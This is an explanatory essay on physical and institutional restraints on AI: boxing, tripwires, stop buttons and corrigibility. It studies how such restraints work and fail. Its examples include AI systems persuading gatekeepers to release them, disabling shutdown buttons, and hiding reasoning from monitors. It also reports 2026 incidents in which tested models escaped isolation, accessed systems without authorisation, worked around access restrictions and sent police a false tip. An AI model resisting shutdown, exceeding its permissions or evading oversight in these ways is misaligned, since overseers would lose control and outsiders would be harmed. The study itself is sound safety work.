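# Ball-and-chain methods: physical and institutional restraints on AI systems and what they cost

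## What external restraints are and how to judge them

An external restraint on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a limit that people place on it through its hardware, its surroundings or the law, and that does not depend on the system's own aims. Examples include a test computer with no internet connection, a chip that stops working when its licence runs out, and a statute that lets an official order a data centre to close. Alignment, the other main approach to making AI safe, means making the system's own aims and conduct match what people intend, so that it would behave well even without restraints. Critics sometimes call external restraints a "ball and chain", an informal label with no fixed definition in the literature.

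In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an employee named Bob, who wants money for himself and has no particular wish to enrich his employer. The employer pays Bob for his work, gives him no access to the company bank account, and relies on the law and social pressure to deter theft. These measures don't make Bob more loyal, whereas hiring someone with no desire to steal would be the equivalent of alignment. Carlsmith separates Bob's options (what he could do if he tried) from his incentives (which of those options are worth taking). Denying him access to the account limits his options, and the threat of prosecution changes his incentives. But if Bob became better at avoiding detection, theft might start to look worthwhile. Restraints on AI have the same weakness, so Carlsmith concludes that they must grow stronger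 as the systems become more capable.

### Models, chips and copies

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both need specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections.

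This processing power is called compute. Engineers measure the compute used in training by counting operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to finish a training run of 10^26 operations. The same run takes about two months on 20,000 such chips, all kept busy.

Many restraints are conceivable only because AI systems need so much hardware. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that compute is far easier to control than software because the chips come through a narrow supply chain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also treats that supply chain as a significant source of leverage, but is fairly pessimistic about the politics of using it.

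External restraints have the most leverage over training. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, as *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the sites that could host a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could train one.

Weights are also data, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without asking its developer. The developer can't recall copies that were stolen or that it published on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of publishing weights as international and irreversible, and adds that people can remove a released model's safeguards fairly easily. A restraint that works through the developer's servers therefore protects against a model only while no one else has a copy. Restraints on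 chips may reach a little further, since even a stolen model needs chips to run.

### Bostrom's four methods of capability control

The best-known classification of these ideas comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is about machines that far exceed human abilities. Bostrom treats controlling them as a version of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting a hired agent to serve the hirer's interests. He divides the possible solutions into two groups. Motivation selection gives the system aims that suit its makers, and corresponds roughly to alignment. Capability control limits what the system can do. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, reproduce Bostrom's definitions of four capability control methods: boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires.

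Boxing confines a system so that it can affect the world only through a restricted, pre-approved channel. The barrier may be physical, such as a sealed room, or informational, such as a terminal that passes only typed questions and answers. The legal scholar John Danaher, in a commentary published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, says Bostrom's main worry about informational barriers is that a person has to read the answers, and a clever system might manipulate that person into letting it out.

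Incentive methods place the system in an environment where cooperating serves its own goals. In Bostrom's most developed example, the system values only reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers. The first token supplies 99 percent of all the satisfaction the system could ever get, the second supplies 99 percent of what remains, and so on. If disobedience carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token and obedience less than 1 percent, disobeying adds at least one percentage point to the risk of losing nearly everything the system values. All later tokens together are worth only the last 1 percent, most of which an obedient system would collect anyway, so it has too little to gain from long-range plotting to justify that risk. Bostrom still doubts that the scheme would be safe. The system might come to distrust the people who hand out the tokens and take precautions against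 them, and those people might be unable to tell whether its work was helping them.

Stunting reduces a system's mental powers or its access to information, for instance through slow hardware, a small memory or restricted data. Too much stunting leaves only ordinary, unintelligent software, but a lightly stunted system may work around its limits. Restricting data may also fail, because a capable system might infer a great deal from a data set that looks harmless, even one confined to peptide chemistry.

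Tripwires are tests that shut an AI system down when they detect danger. Some monitor its behaviour for attempts to breach containment, some check for sudden jumps in its abilities, and others inspect its internal processing. The developers may be the weak point, because they could lose patience with repeated shutdowns and disable the tripwires.

Most current proposals fit somewhere on this list. Throttling (slowing a system without stopping it) and compute caps (limits on the processing power that may go into a model) are both forms of stunting. An off-switch is the last part of a tripwire, whether or not an automatic detector triggers it. Incentive methods fit the definition of external restraint poorly, because reward tokens restrain only a system that wants them. Danaher similarly objects in the IEET commentary that these methods seem to overlap with motivation selection.

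Bostrom regards all of these methods as a supplement. *Superintelligence 20*, part of an online reading group's notes on his book, explains that capability control is a short-term measure and that people will eventually have to choose what AI systems want. One reason is that containment weakens as the contained system gets smarter. "Sooner or later, it will out," Bostrom writes. The other, as *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) restates it, is that stunting a system limits its usefulness, and if the stunting is radical, some other system will set off the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Bostrom fears. *Superintelligence 13*, the group's notes on capability control, extends this concern to boxing and tripwires, which seem to stall a superintelligence without giving anyone a safe way to use it fully.

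### The case for restraint

Supporters of restraints can accept all of that and still want them now, because nobody can yet verify that a model is aligned. A model may recognise that it is being tested and then understate its abilities or conceal its aims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists evaluations that work despite such concealment among its research priorities. Inspecting a model's internals does not verify its alignment either, because researchers have trouble understanding how it reasons. If alignment may have failed without anyone noticing, a safeguard that works regardless is worth having.

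The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that for people to lose control of a system, the system needs both the capability to undermine control and a propensity to use it that way. Propensity is hard to measure. An external restraint does not change that propensity but tries to remove the opportunity to act on it. Even a partly successful restraint can be useful. The essay *Option control* argues that when a takeover would be hard to pull off, a system can have weaker inhibitions and larger ambitions before a takeover becomes its best choice, so restraint widens the margin for error in alignment.

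There is also an engineering argument for capability controls. Kaindl and Ferdigg, who work on how to specify what software must do, expect existing methods to be adequate for specifying these controls, because they are a familiar kind of constraint, but expect motivation selection to be much harder to specify. However, specifying a constraint is easier than enforcing it against a capable opponent.

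The political argument for restraints rests on recent events. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI, and had roamed the internet unchecked for four days, using exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a company that notices a serious problem in a competitor's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that capable systems can do serious damage without anyone stopping them promptly. It both supports and weakens the argument for restraints, because by the supporters' own account the models broke free of controls that were already there.

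Supporters of restraints can reasonably hope to gain time. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* describes a "sweet spot" of systems that are too weak to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place, but strong enough to help a great deal with problems such as alignment. Restraints look most promising for those systems. For a full superintelligence, Carlsmith thinks people will probably also need a mature science of shaping its motives.

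The value of the approach then depends on how long the sweet spot lasts. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that if systems come to improve themselves very quickly, no operator will be able to reduce a running system's intelligence fast enough, so containment must be in place beforehand. Although the paper favours control, it acknowledges that if a system could engineer a catastrophe from existing knowledge, by digital routes that avoid every physical bottleneck, control would ultimately be futile and only alignment would remain.

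### Four questions for any restraint

Arguments about restraint in general go only so far, because a sealed laboratory and a shutdown law have little in common in practice. Four questions make particular proposals easier to compare:

1. Which threat does it address: the system, its user, or a thief?
2. Does it still work when that party resists?
3. Who is the key holder, the person or body able to trigger, renew or lift it?
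4. What does it cost people, and possibly the system?

The threats call for different tools. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, give the example of a criminal who misuses a commercial model. The provider can block that person's network address or cut off their access. An AI agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures and much more coordination. Closing an account does not stop a thief who has copied the weights and runs the model on their own machines. Threats can also combine, as when a user instructs a system to undermine human control. The restraint then has to withstand both the user and the system.

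Restraints that look sound on paper tend to fail when the system resists them. Suppose that human reviewers check one in ten of a system's actions at random, because checking them all costs too much. A system that needs five harmful actions to reach its goal will get all five past the reviewers about 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Even a reviewer who catches the fourth may be too late if the actions come within seconds of each other. Carlsmith thinks the central difficulty is that a sufficiently advanced system could use strategies that people would not recognise as dangerous while watching them unfold. Colgan and colleagues consider how an emergency shutdown might fail because the developer is unwilling, the developer is unable, the monitoring is compromised and officials cannot agree in time. These four failures would be very unlikely to coincide as independent accidents,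 but a hostile system would try to cause them all together, so ordinary reliability figures are a poor guide to the risk.

Control over an AI system's restraints rarely rests with one party. Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses to a runaway system, carried out by different parties. Developers and the firms that deploy their models do the monitoring. Developers and cloud companies can revoke passwords and network access, and developers can shut down the model itself, at least where they control the machines it runs on. Beyond that, the data centre's operator can close the facility, internet carriers can cut its connections, and finally a utility, grid operator or government can disconnect the electricity. The legal authority to order a step may sit with someone who can carry out none of them. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill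 AI?*, complain that lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Some opponents fear the switch more than the emergency it is meant to stop, as in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Even if that prediction is wrong, a control able to stop every major AI service is an obvious target for attackers and gives considerable power to whoever holds it legitimately.

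Broader restraints disrupt more people. Disconnecting one chip inconveniences few, while cutting power to a whole data centre also stops the work of customers who have nothing to do with the emergency. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. Even without an emergency, a boxed or slowed system does less useful work every day, so its owner always has a reason to relax the restraint. Some AI systems may also have interests that confinement or shutdown would harm. Whether they do is unsettled, but the question already matters in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people who grow attached to AI systems may try to remove the systems' restrictions on ethical grounds.

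## Isolation: running a system cut off from the world

Isolation, which Bostrom calls boxing, takes several forms. In the strictest, the system's computer has no network connection, which engineers call an air gap. A looser form gives the system a narrow channel, such as a text terminal, to a few approved people. Operators can also limit what the system does with its channel. A system that only answers people's questions and leaves every action to them is often called an oracle. These arrangements are easy to combine. For example, an oracle could run on an air-gapped machine in a locked room and exchange typed messages with three people.

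An air gap guards against a system copying itself elsewhere and against a thief stealing the weights over a network. It does little against an employee who carries the weights out on a drive, and the operators can always reconnect the machine. A narrow channel limits what the system can tell people and what it can learn about them. The oracle rule requires a human decision before the system's output affects the world, which helps only to the extent that people decide well.

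Alexey Turchin's *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021) lists many ways to isolate a system, some practical and some fanciful. Operators could delay every message, or give the system an old, frozen copy of the internet instead of the live one. They could put the computer on the Moon, where there is no stray internet connection. They could encrypt the system's whole world so that it never learns real facts, though heavier encryption makes it less useful. Size may also help, because a larger system takes longer to copy out over a network. A petabyte takes about three months to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line, while 100 gigabytes takes less than 15 minutes.

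### Vinge's fast prisoner

Isolation drew objections long before anyone had a system worth isolating. Eric Drexler, known for work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, then examine and safely use their results. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

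Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, an hour the masters spend reading a message gives the prisoner 114 years to plan the next one. Vinge expects such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but two weeks would give it about 38,000 years of thought. He calls a mind that is only faster than a human's "weak superhumanity" and suspects that a mind better in kind would differ profoundly, since a dog's mind would probably not reach human insight however fast it ran.

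The thought experiment is a good reason to distrust advice from a mind that has had centuries to prepare it. It is a weaker reason to call confinement impossible, because it assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, keeps thinking between messages and remembers earlier ones. Operators can prevent the last two by stopping the program after each answer and wiping its memory. A prisoner who knows nothing about the lock also can't deduce its design just by thinking longer. This limit is less reassuring today, because developers train models on enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them a good deal of information about people and computers from the start.

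### What twenty answers can carry

Suppose a laboratory has a numbered list of about a million candidate drugs and a boxed system that can only answer yes or no. The staff ask whether the best candidate is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on. Each answer halves the list, so twenty answers are enough to pick out a single drug, because 2 to the 20th power is 1,048,576. The answers carry only 20 bits of information, but they may save years of testing.

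The same 20 answers let the system choose which of a million compounds people will make. If the system had its own aims and one of the compounds served them, it could have led the staff to that compound just as easily. No filter can block the system's influence without also blocking its usefulness, because both consist of the same 20 bits. The staff can check the result, which works well for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, but badly for a drug whose side effects appear after ten years.

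At least in this example people wrote the list, so the worst outcome is the worst item on it. Each further answer doubles the number of options, and 30 answers can pick one out of more than a billion. Once the system may write free text, people can no longer list everything it might say. At roughly one bit per character for ordinary English, a page of 2,000 characters can carry any of about 10^602 different messages. Free text is much more useful to the staff, because the system can propose a drug that nobody had thought of and explain why it should work, but an explanation can also persuade people of something false.

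If the staff let the system write software, they get tools that work faster than they could, but they also start running code that few of them will read in full. Web access keeps the system's answers current and gives it a way out. Turchin notes that internet access can hardly be read-only, since a computer has to keep sending requests in order to read anything. Letting the system place orders and run equipment itself saves the most labour, but its output then takes effect without a human decision.

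Frequent use also increases the total information a channel carries. A thousand sessions of 20 answers carry 20,000 bits, as much as ten of those pages. A system that can remember or reconstruct its earlier answers could spread one plan across many sessions.

For these reasons Turchin thinks a thin output channel adds some safety, "but not much". He has some evidence from a role-play devised by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a person playing the AI persuaded the gatekeeper to release them using only text. A game between people shows little about how often a real system would succeed, but it does show that even a human can persuade a gatekeeper. Turchin's countermeasures place controls on operators similar to those airlines place on pilots. No single person may release the system, supervisors watch the operators, delays give everyone time to think, and software monitors the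 staff for signs of emotional change or improper access to data.

An oracle can also do harm without leaving its box. Turchin recalls an example by the novelist Stanisław Lem, in which an AI changes the recipe for toothpaste because it has calculated that the new one will slowly reduce human fertility and so solve the world's ecological problems. Because people would carry out every step themselves, neither sealing the computer nor watching only for escape attempts would prevent the harm.

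### More than fifty measures

If each barrier leaks, it makes sense to use many. Turchin assembles more than 50 ideas into a design modelled on a nuclear power plant, where engineers rely on several layers of defence because they expect any one to fail sometimes. The innermost layer is a design that fails safely. Automatic circuit breakers and limits on capability surround it, followed by isolation itself and then emergency measures against a system that has already escaped.

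Turchin emphasises the circuit breakers most. These are tripwires meant to catch what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, when a system that has behaved well begins to work against its owners. A system can't conceal its thoughts before it has decided to conceal them, so that decision might be briefly visible. A second, simpler AI could read the system's reasoning and shut the system down at the first sign of secrecy or of plans to leave the box. This was mostly hypothetical in 2021, since systems then produced no readable reasoning. Current models write out their reasoning, and Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), asks outside evaluators to monitor it continuously during tests. The company also disclosed that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the written reasoning itself in some training runs. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide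 what it is doing.

Turchin estimates the combined odds by supposing that each of about 30 measures has a 90 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4 percent. As with emergency shutdowns, the weak point is the assumption of independence, because one trusted administrator or one piece of shared software could let a hostile system past many measures at once. If the 30 measures amount to only five independent ones, the chance that all of them fail rises to 59 percent.

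The risk of disaster also grows with the number of questions people put to an oracle. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 1,000 questions safely is about 90 percent. It falls to 37 percent at 10,000 questions and is close to zero at 100,000. Turchin therefore wants people to save the most capable systems for a small number of questions and use narrower software for everything else. They might even use one question to have the oracle write a narrow program that searches for drugs, so that nobody needs to consult the oracle about drugs again. A commercial chatbot, which answers far more than 100,000 questions a day, would need a much lower risk per question.

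Turchin concludes that the complete set of measures has a fair chance of holding a system of about human level, but not a superintelligence. The best use of the box is therefore to stop a system of about human level from improving itself into a superintelligence. Turchin guesses that operators might safely run a system equal to ten people working together, and that one equal to more than 1,000 people would break most of the defences. Turchin says these thresholds are intuition. There is no agreed way to measure a system in units of people, and an AI may be far above human level at breaking into computers while still below it at much else.

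### What computability theory rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that no general method can guarantee containment. Their proof rests on Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

The halting problem asks whether a program run on a given input will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and every input. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

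Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control strategy that blocks a machine's actions when there is reason to predict harm to humans and allows them otherwise. A perfect strategy of this kind needs a procedure, which they call Harm, that takes any program with its input and always reports correctly whether running it would hurt people. Their proof shows that Harm cannot exist:

1. Assume that Harm exists, and choose any program T with any input I.
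2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. This new program hurts people if T stops, and otherwise never gets that far.
4. Harm's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

They connect this to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program and would take in data as complex as the state of the world. If so, no procedure could contain every such machine and still let it do all its harmless work.

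The proof is sound, but it is about all possible programs, and people who run a laboratory need to know about one. An undecidable problem can have many instances that are easy to decide. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops will halt. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of the "busy beaver", a small program that writes as many symbols as possible before it halts. No general procedure can recognise busy beavers, and in 2016 researchers still had not resolved about 40 programs with only five internal states. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case in 2024, though the general problem remains undecidable.

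In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general procedure can test whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They reply that developers can choose which programs to build. Developers could assemble systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and could require every system to stop after finitely many steps. Engineers already verify restricted programs in this way for uses such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it will help with superintelligence, because a machine meant to tackle epidemics or poverty needs more freedom than those restrictions allow. Their doubt is reasonable for present technology at least, since nobody builds today's large models out of proven parts.

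An actual box also doesn't have to do what the theorem proves impossible. An air gap blocks harmful and harmless programs alike, so it doesn't depend on predicting what either will do. Operators can also use a cautious checker that may answer "don't know", and block whatever it fails to clear. Neither method meets the paper's definition of containment, since both stop some harmless actions, but this makes the system less useful, not less safe. Prediction becomes necessary when people want to use the system's output and someone has to judge whether a particular output is safe. The theorem is thus best read as a limit on having perfect safety and full use together. It doesn't estimate how likely a particular system is to escape. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, though they doubt that this confidence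 should extend to a superintelligence.

### Whether isolation is simpler than alignment

Supporters of isolation often argue that limits are easier to specify than motives. An engineer can write down the whole goal: no connection, few visitors and limited messages. The staff who talk to the system don't need the power to release it, and managers can rotate them, train them to resist persuasion and keep the system's answers dry. Supporters add that incomplete containment still gives people more time, whereas incomplete alignment could be catastrophic.

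The last claim is too strong, since a system with even a weak aversion to causing harm is less likely to look for a way out of its box. Replies to the rest of the argument concern how long isolation lasts, what its drawbacks are and how well people carry it out. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shares Bostrom's view that capability controls are only temporary. Yampolskiy grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully verifiable, but concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, where being mostly safe is not enough. Supporters who want isolation only to gain time can agree with nearly all of this.

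Proponents of isolation have more trouble answering objections about its practical drawbacks. Turchin expects a full containment system to take hundreds or thousands of people several years and to cost billions of dollars, and it might become obsolete when a new form of AI appears. The strictest isolation might leave a system fit for little besides abstract mathematics. A careful developer would lose ground to careless ones, and an elaborate box might tempt its owners into more dangerous experiments. Vinge had similarly argued that rules built into a machine's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would make it less able, and that competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

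The events of 2026 are mainly evidence about how well people carry out isolation. In July, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), OpenAI models under test left an isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Supporters of a shutdown law cite this breach. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside evaluator left internet access on by mistake. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of defence.

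This suggests that isolation is harder to achieve than to describe. A company may run thousands of tests, and one wrong setting in one of them is enough to break the isolation. None of this refutes Turchin, whose design has dozens of layers.

The Anthropic incidents also cast doubt on a subtler form of isolation, placing a system in a simulated world. Turchin suggests that a system which can't tell whether its surroundings are real will behave well because it fears being shut down for misconduct in a simulation. In the July incidents, the evaluators had told the models that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's preliminary finding was that the models may have interpreted evidence of the real internet in ways that let them keep believing this. A system that believes its surroundings are simulated may take less care. Anthropic now advises evaluators to instruct a model not to use the internet,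 rather than assure it that it has no access.

### What unplugging costs

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also halted higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still closed at the end of August. When the cybersecurity tests resumed, they ran by default in a sealed environment connected only to the model, although Anthropic acknowledged that some tests may need the internet.

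The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar change. It used to deliberately switch on internet access in its cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 such runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard.

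In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Loupia reported in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (2026). In one of the cases behind the decision, Claude Haiku 4.5 was being tested when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. The company judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Europa Press reported in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) that the suspension would last until Anthropic could guarantee control of its agents.

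The suspension protects outsiders from the tests, but it also makes the tests less like the work customers give these models, much of which takes place on the live web. Evaluators can substitute a frozen copy of the internet or a simulated one, but a frozen page doesn't react when a model submits a form, and a model may recognize that a simulated site is fake. Some kinds of misconduct may therefore not appear until after release, when customers run the models on connected systems.

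## A stop button on a system that has goals of its own

Customers who run a model on connected systems need a way to stop it if it starts to do damage. Ordinary software is simple to stop because it does nothing to keep its user from closing it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider a system capable enough to think of ways to avoid being shut down. It could disable the shutdown code, block access to the stop button, talk its operators out of pressing it, or build a second system that has no button.

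### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, which it values at 10. It values being off at 0, because then there is no coffee. If there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, leaving the button alone is worth 8 on average. If disabling the button takes time and effort that the robot counts as a loss of 1, disabling it is worth 9, so the robot disables it.

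A machine could resist shutdown even if its makers never programmed it to preserve itself, though some people have argued otherwise. The coffee robot has no such programming, and would resist only because it can't deliver coffee once it is shut down. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same holds for a system meant to cure a disease or make money. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that results of this kind follow directly from choosing whichever action has the highest expected value.

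*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the argument to agents that see only part of their surroundings. In its model, the system receives no reward after shutdown but a positive reward in some outcomes that people consider catastrophic, so it ranks those outcomes above being shut down.

The argument has exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to be off. It is also about an idealised agent with an explicit goal, which is at best a rough description of today's language models. Still, in tests some current models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

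A stop button is only partly an external restraint. If the system can tamper with the button or influence the person who presses it, whether the button works depends on what the system is trying to do. Switches that software cannot reach would prevent some kinds of tampering, but a system could still persuade people not to use them.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a system could have a positive reason to leave its switch alone. They changed the system's goal to doing what is good for a particular person, and made it unsure what that is. The system, a robot, is considering an action whose value to the person is u. The person knows u, while the robot has only beliefs about it.

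The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Acting is worth E[u], the average of u over everything the robot considers possible, and switching off is worth 0. A robot that ignores the person can therefore expect at most max(E[u], 0). If it defers to someone who judges correctly, that person allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative. The outcome is worth max(u, 0) in each case, so deferring is worth E[max(u, 0)].

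Deferring is never the worse choice here. max(u, 0) is always at least u and at least 0, so its average, E[max(u, 0)], is at least max(E[u], 0). Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative, because the person's decision then prevents a mistake that the robot could have made alone.

For example, suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

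| The robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 8 |

The robot is fairly confident that the action is good, but it still doubles its expected value by letting the person decide. The extra 4 comes from avoiding a 20 percent chance of losing 20. In effect, the person's choice gives the robot free information about u, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to the standard result in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

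This differs from the coffee robot's position because a press of the button by a competent person is evidence that the action was a bad idea. A bolt of lightning that disabled the robot would provide no evidence about u, so the robot would have every reason to take shelter from it.

### When the person makes mistakes

Real people press buttons by accident and fail to press them when they should. Suppose the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e, which contributes 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e), or 8 − 8e, and a bad one goes ahead with probability e, which contributes −0.2 × 20 × e, or −4e. Deferring is therefore worth 8 − 12e to the robot.

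Acting at once is still worth 4, so deferring is better only when e is below one third. If the person decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 2, and the robot would do better to bypass them.

The limit depends heavily on how confident the robot is. If it thinks the action is 99 percent likely to be good, with the same payoffs, it will defer only to a judge who errs less than about 2 percent of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − e) from deferring, where e is the judge's error rate, so it expects no gain from deferring to a perfect judge and a loss from deferring to any other.

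The robot's confidence may be mistaken. Suppose the true odds are 80 percent, the robot believes they are 99 percent, and the person errs one time in ten. The robot acts at once and gets 4 on average, although deferring would have been worth 6.8. An overconfident system will therefore override people who know better, believing that it is helping them.

A system is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the child a big red off-switch would be irresponsible, because the car can act correctly on its own and the child couldn't tell whether anything was wrong. But a system with greatly superhuman abilities might come to treat most adults much like the toddler.

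They also study people who err mainly on small matters. Someone of this kind might wrongly stop the +10 action 27 percent of the time but wrongly allow the −20 action only 12 percent of the time, which makes deferring worth about 5.4. If the robot's beliefs about u follow a bell curve, the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

σ²S − |μ|C.

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of u, and the variance σ² measures its uncertainty. C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and S measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the true value of u. The robot has the most reason to defer when it is unsure of u and the person's decision responds strongly to u. When the person's choices have nothing to do with u, S is zero and deferring has no advantage.

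The game leaves out other ways of learning what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. This is a large omission for a system that can read its owner's messages or search the web. The result also covers only one decision, whereas a working agent makes thousands and may learn from each how reliable its overseer is.

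### Rewarding a system for shutting down

A year earlier, Soares and colleagues had taken the opposite approach, trying to add acceptable shutdown behaviour to a system whose main goal might be wrong. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. Besides letting its programmers shut it down, a corrigible system doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and builds new systems only if those are corrigible too.

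The obvious remedy for the coffee robot is to reward it for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the reward is too small, the robot still gains by disabling the button. If the reward is 20, the robot gets 12 on average by carrying on normally (an 80 percent chance of 10 and a 20 percent chance of 20), but 19 by giving up 1 to make sure that someone presses the button. A robot that couldn't reach its own button might do something harmful on purpose to make its operators press it.

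A reward of exactly 10 removes both reasons to tamper with the button, since the robot then expects 10 whether or not anyone presses it. If guaranteeing or preventing a press lowers the robot's total reward by 1, any reward between 5 and 11.25 also works. If it lowers the total by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.5 and about 10.1. More capable systems will probably lose less by tampering, so designers will have to set the reward most precisely for the systems whose mistakes would be most serious.

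The correct reward also changes as the system's prospects change. If the robot wins a lottery and can now buy a coffee plantation, a reward of 10 no longer makes up for being off. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the shutdown reward to match what the system would have expected to achieve if nobody had pressed the button. Soares and colleagues prove that, in their simple version of this scheme, the system won't give up even the smallest amount of reward merely to change the chance of a press.

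They then show that the scheme fails in two ways. Suppose the system gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it gets 5 on average. But it could build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which is worth 10, so the scheme gives the system 10 for being shut down too. The system gets 10 however the coin lands, so it does better by building the arm. In a more dangerous setting, a system might commit itself to destructive acts whenever things went badly, so that people would shut it down.

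The other failure is that machines a system builds may keep running after the system itself is shut down. Suppose it writes software to control heavy machinery on a construction site, and could make the machinery stop when someone presses the button. Under utility indifference, it won't accept even a slight delay to include that feature, because the compensation makes up for whatever goes wrong after shutdown.

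A related approach is to build agents that behave as if they will never be shut down, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls ignorance. Some common learning methods already produce such agents. They have no reason to resist the button, but they don't prepare for it either, so they may leave work in a dangerous state when someone presses it.

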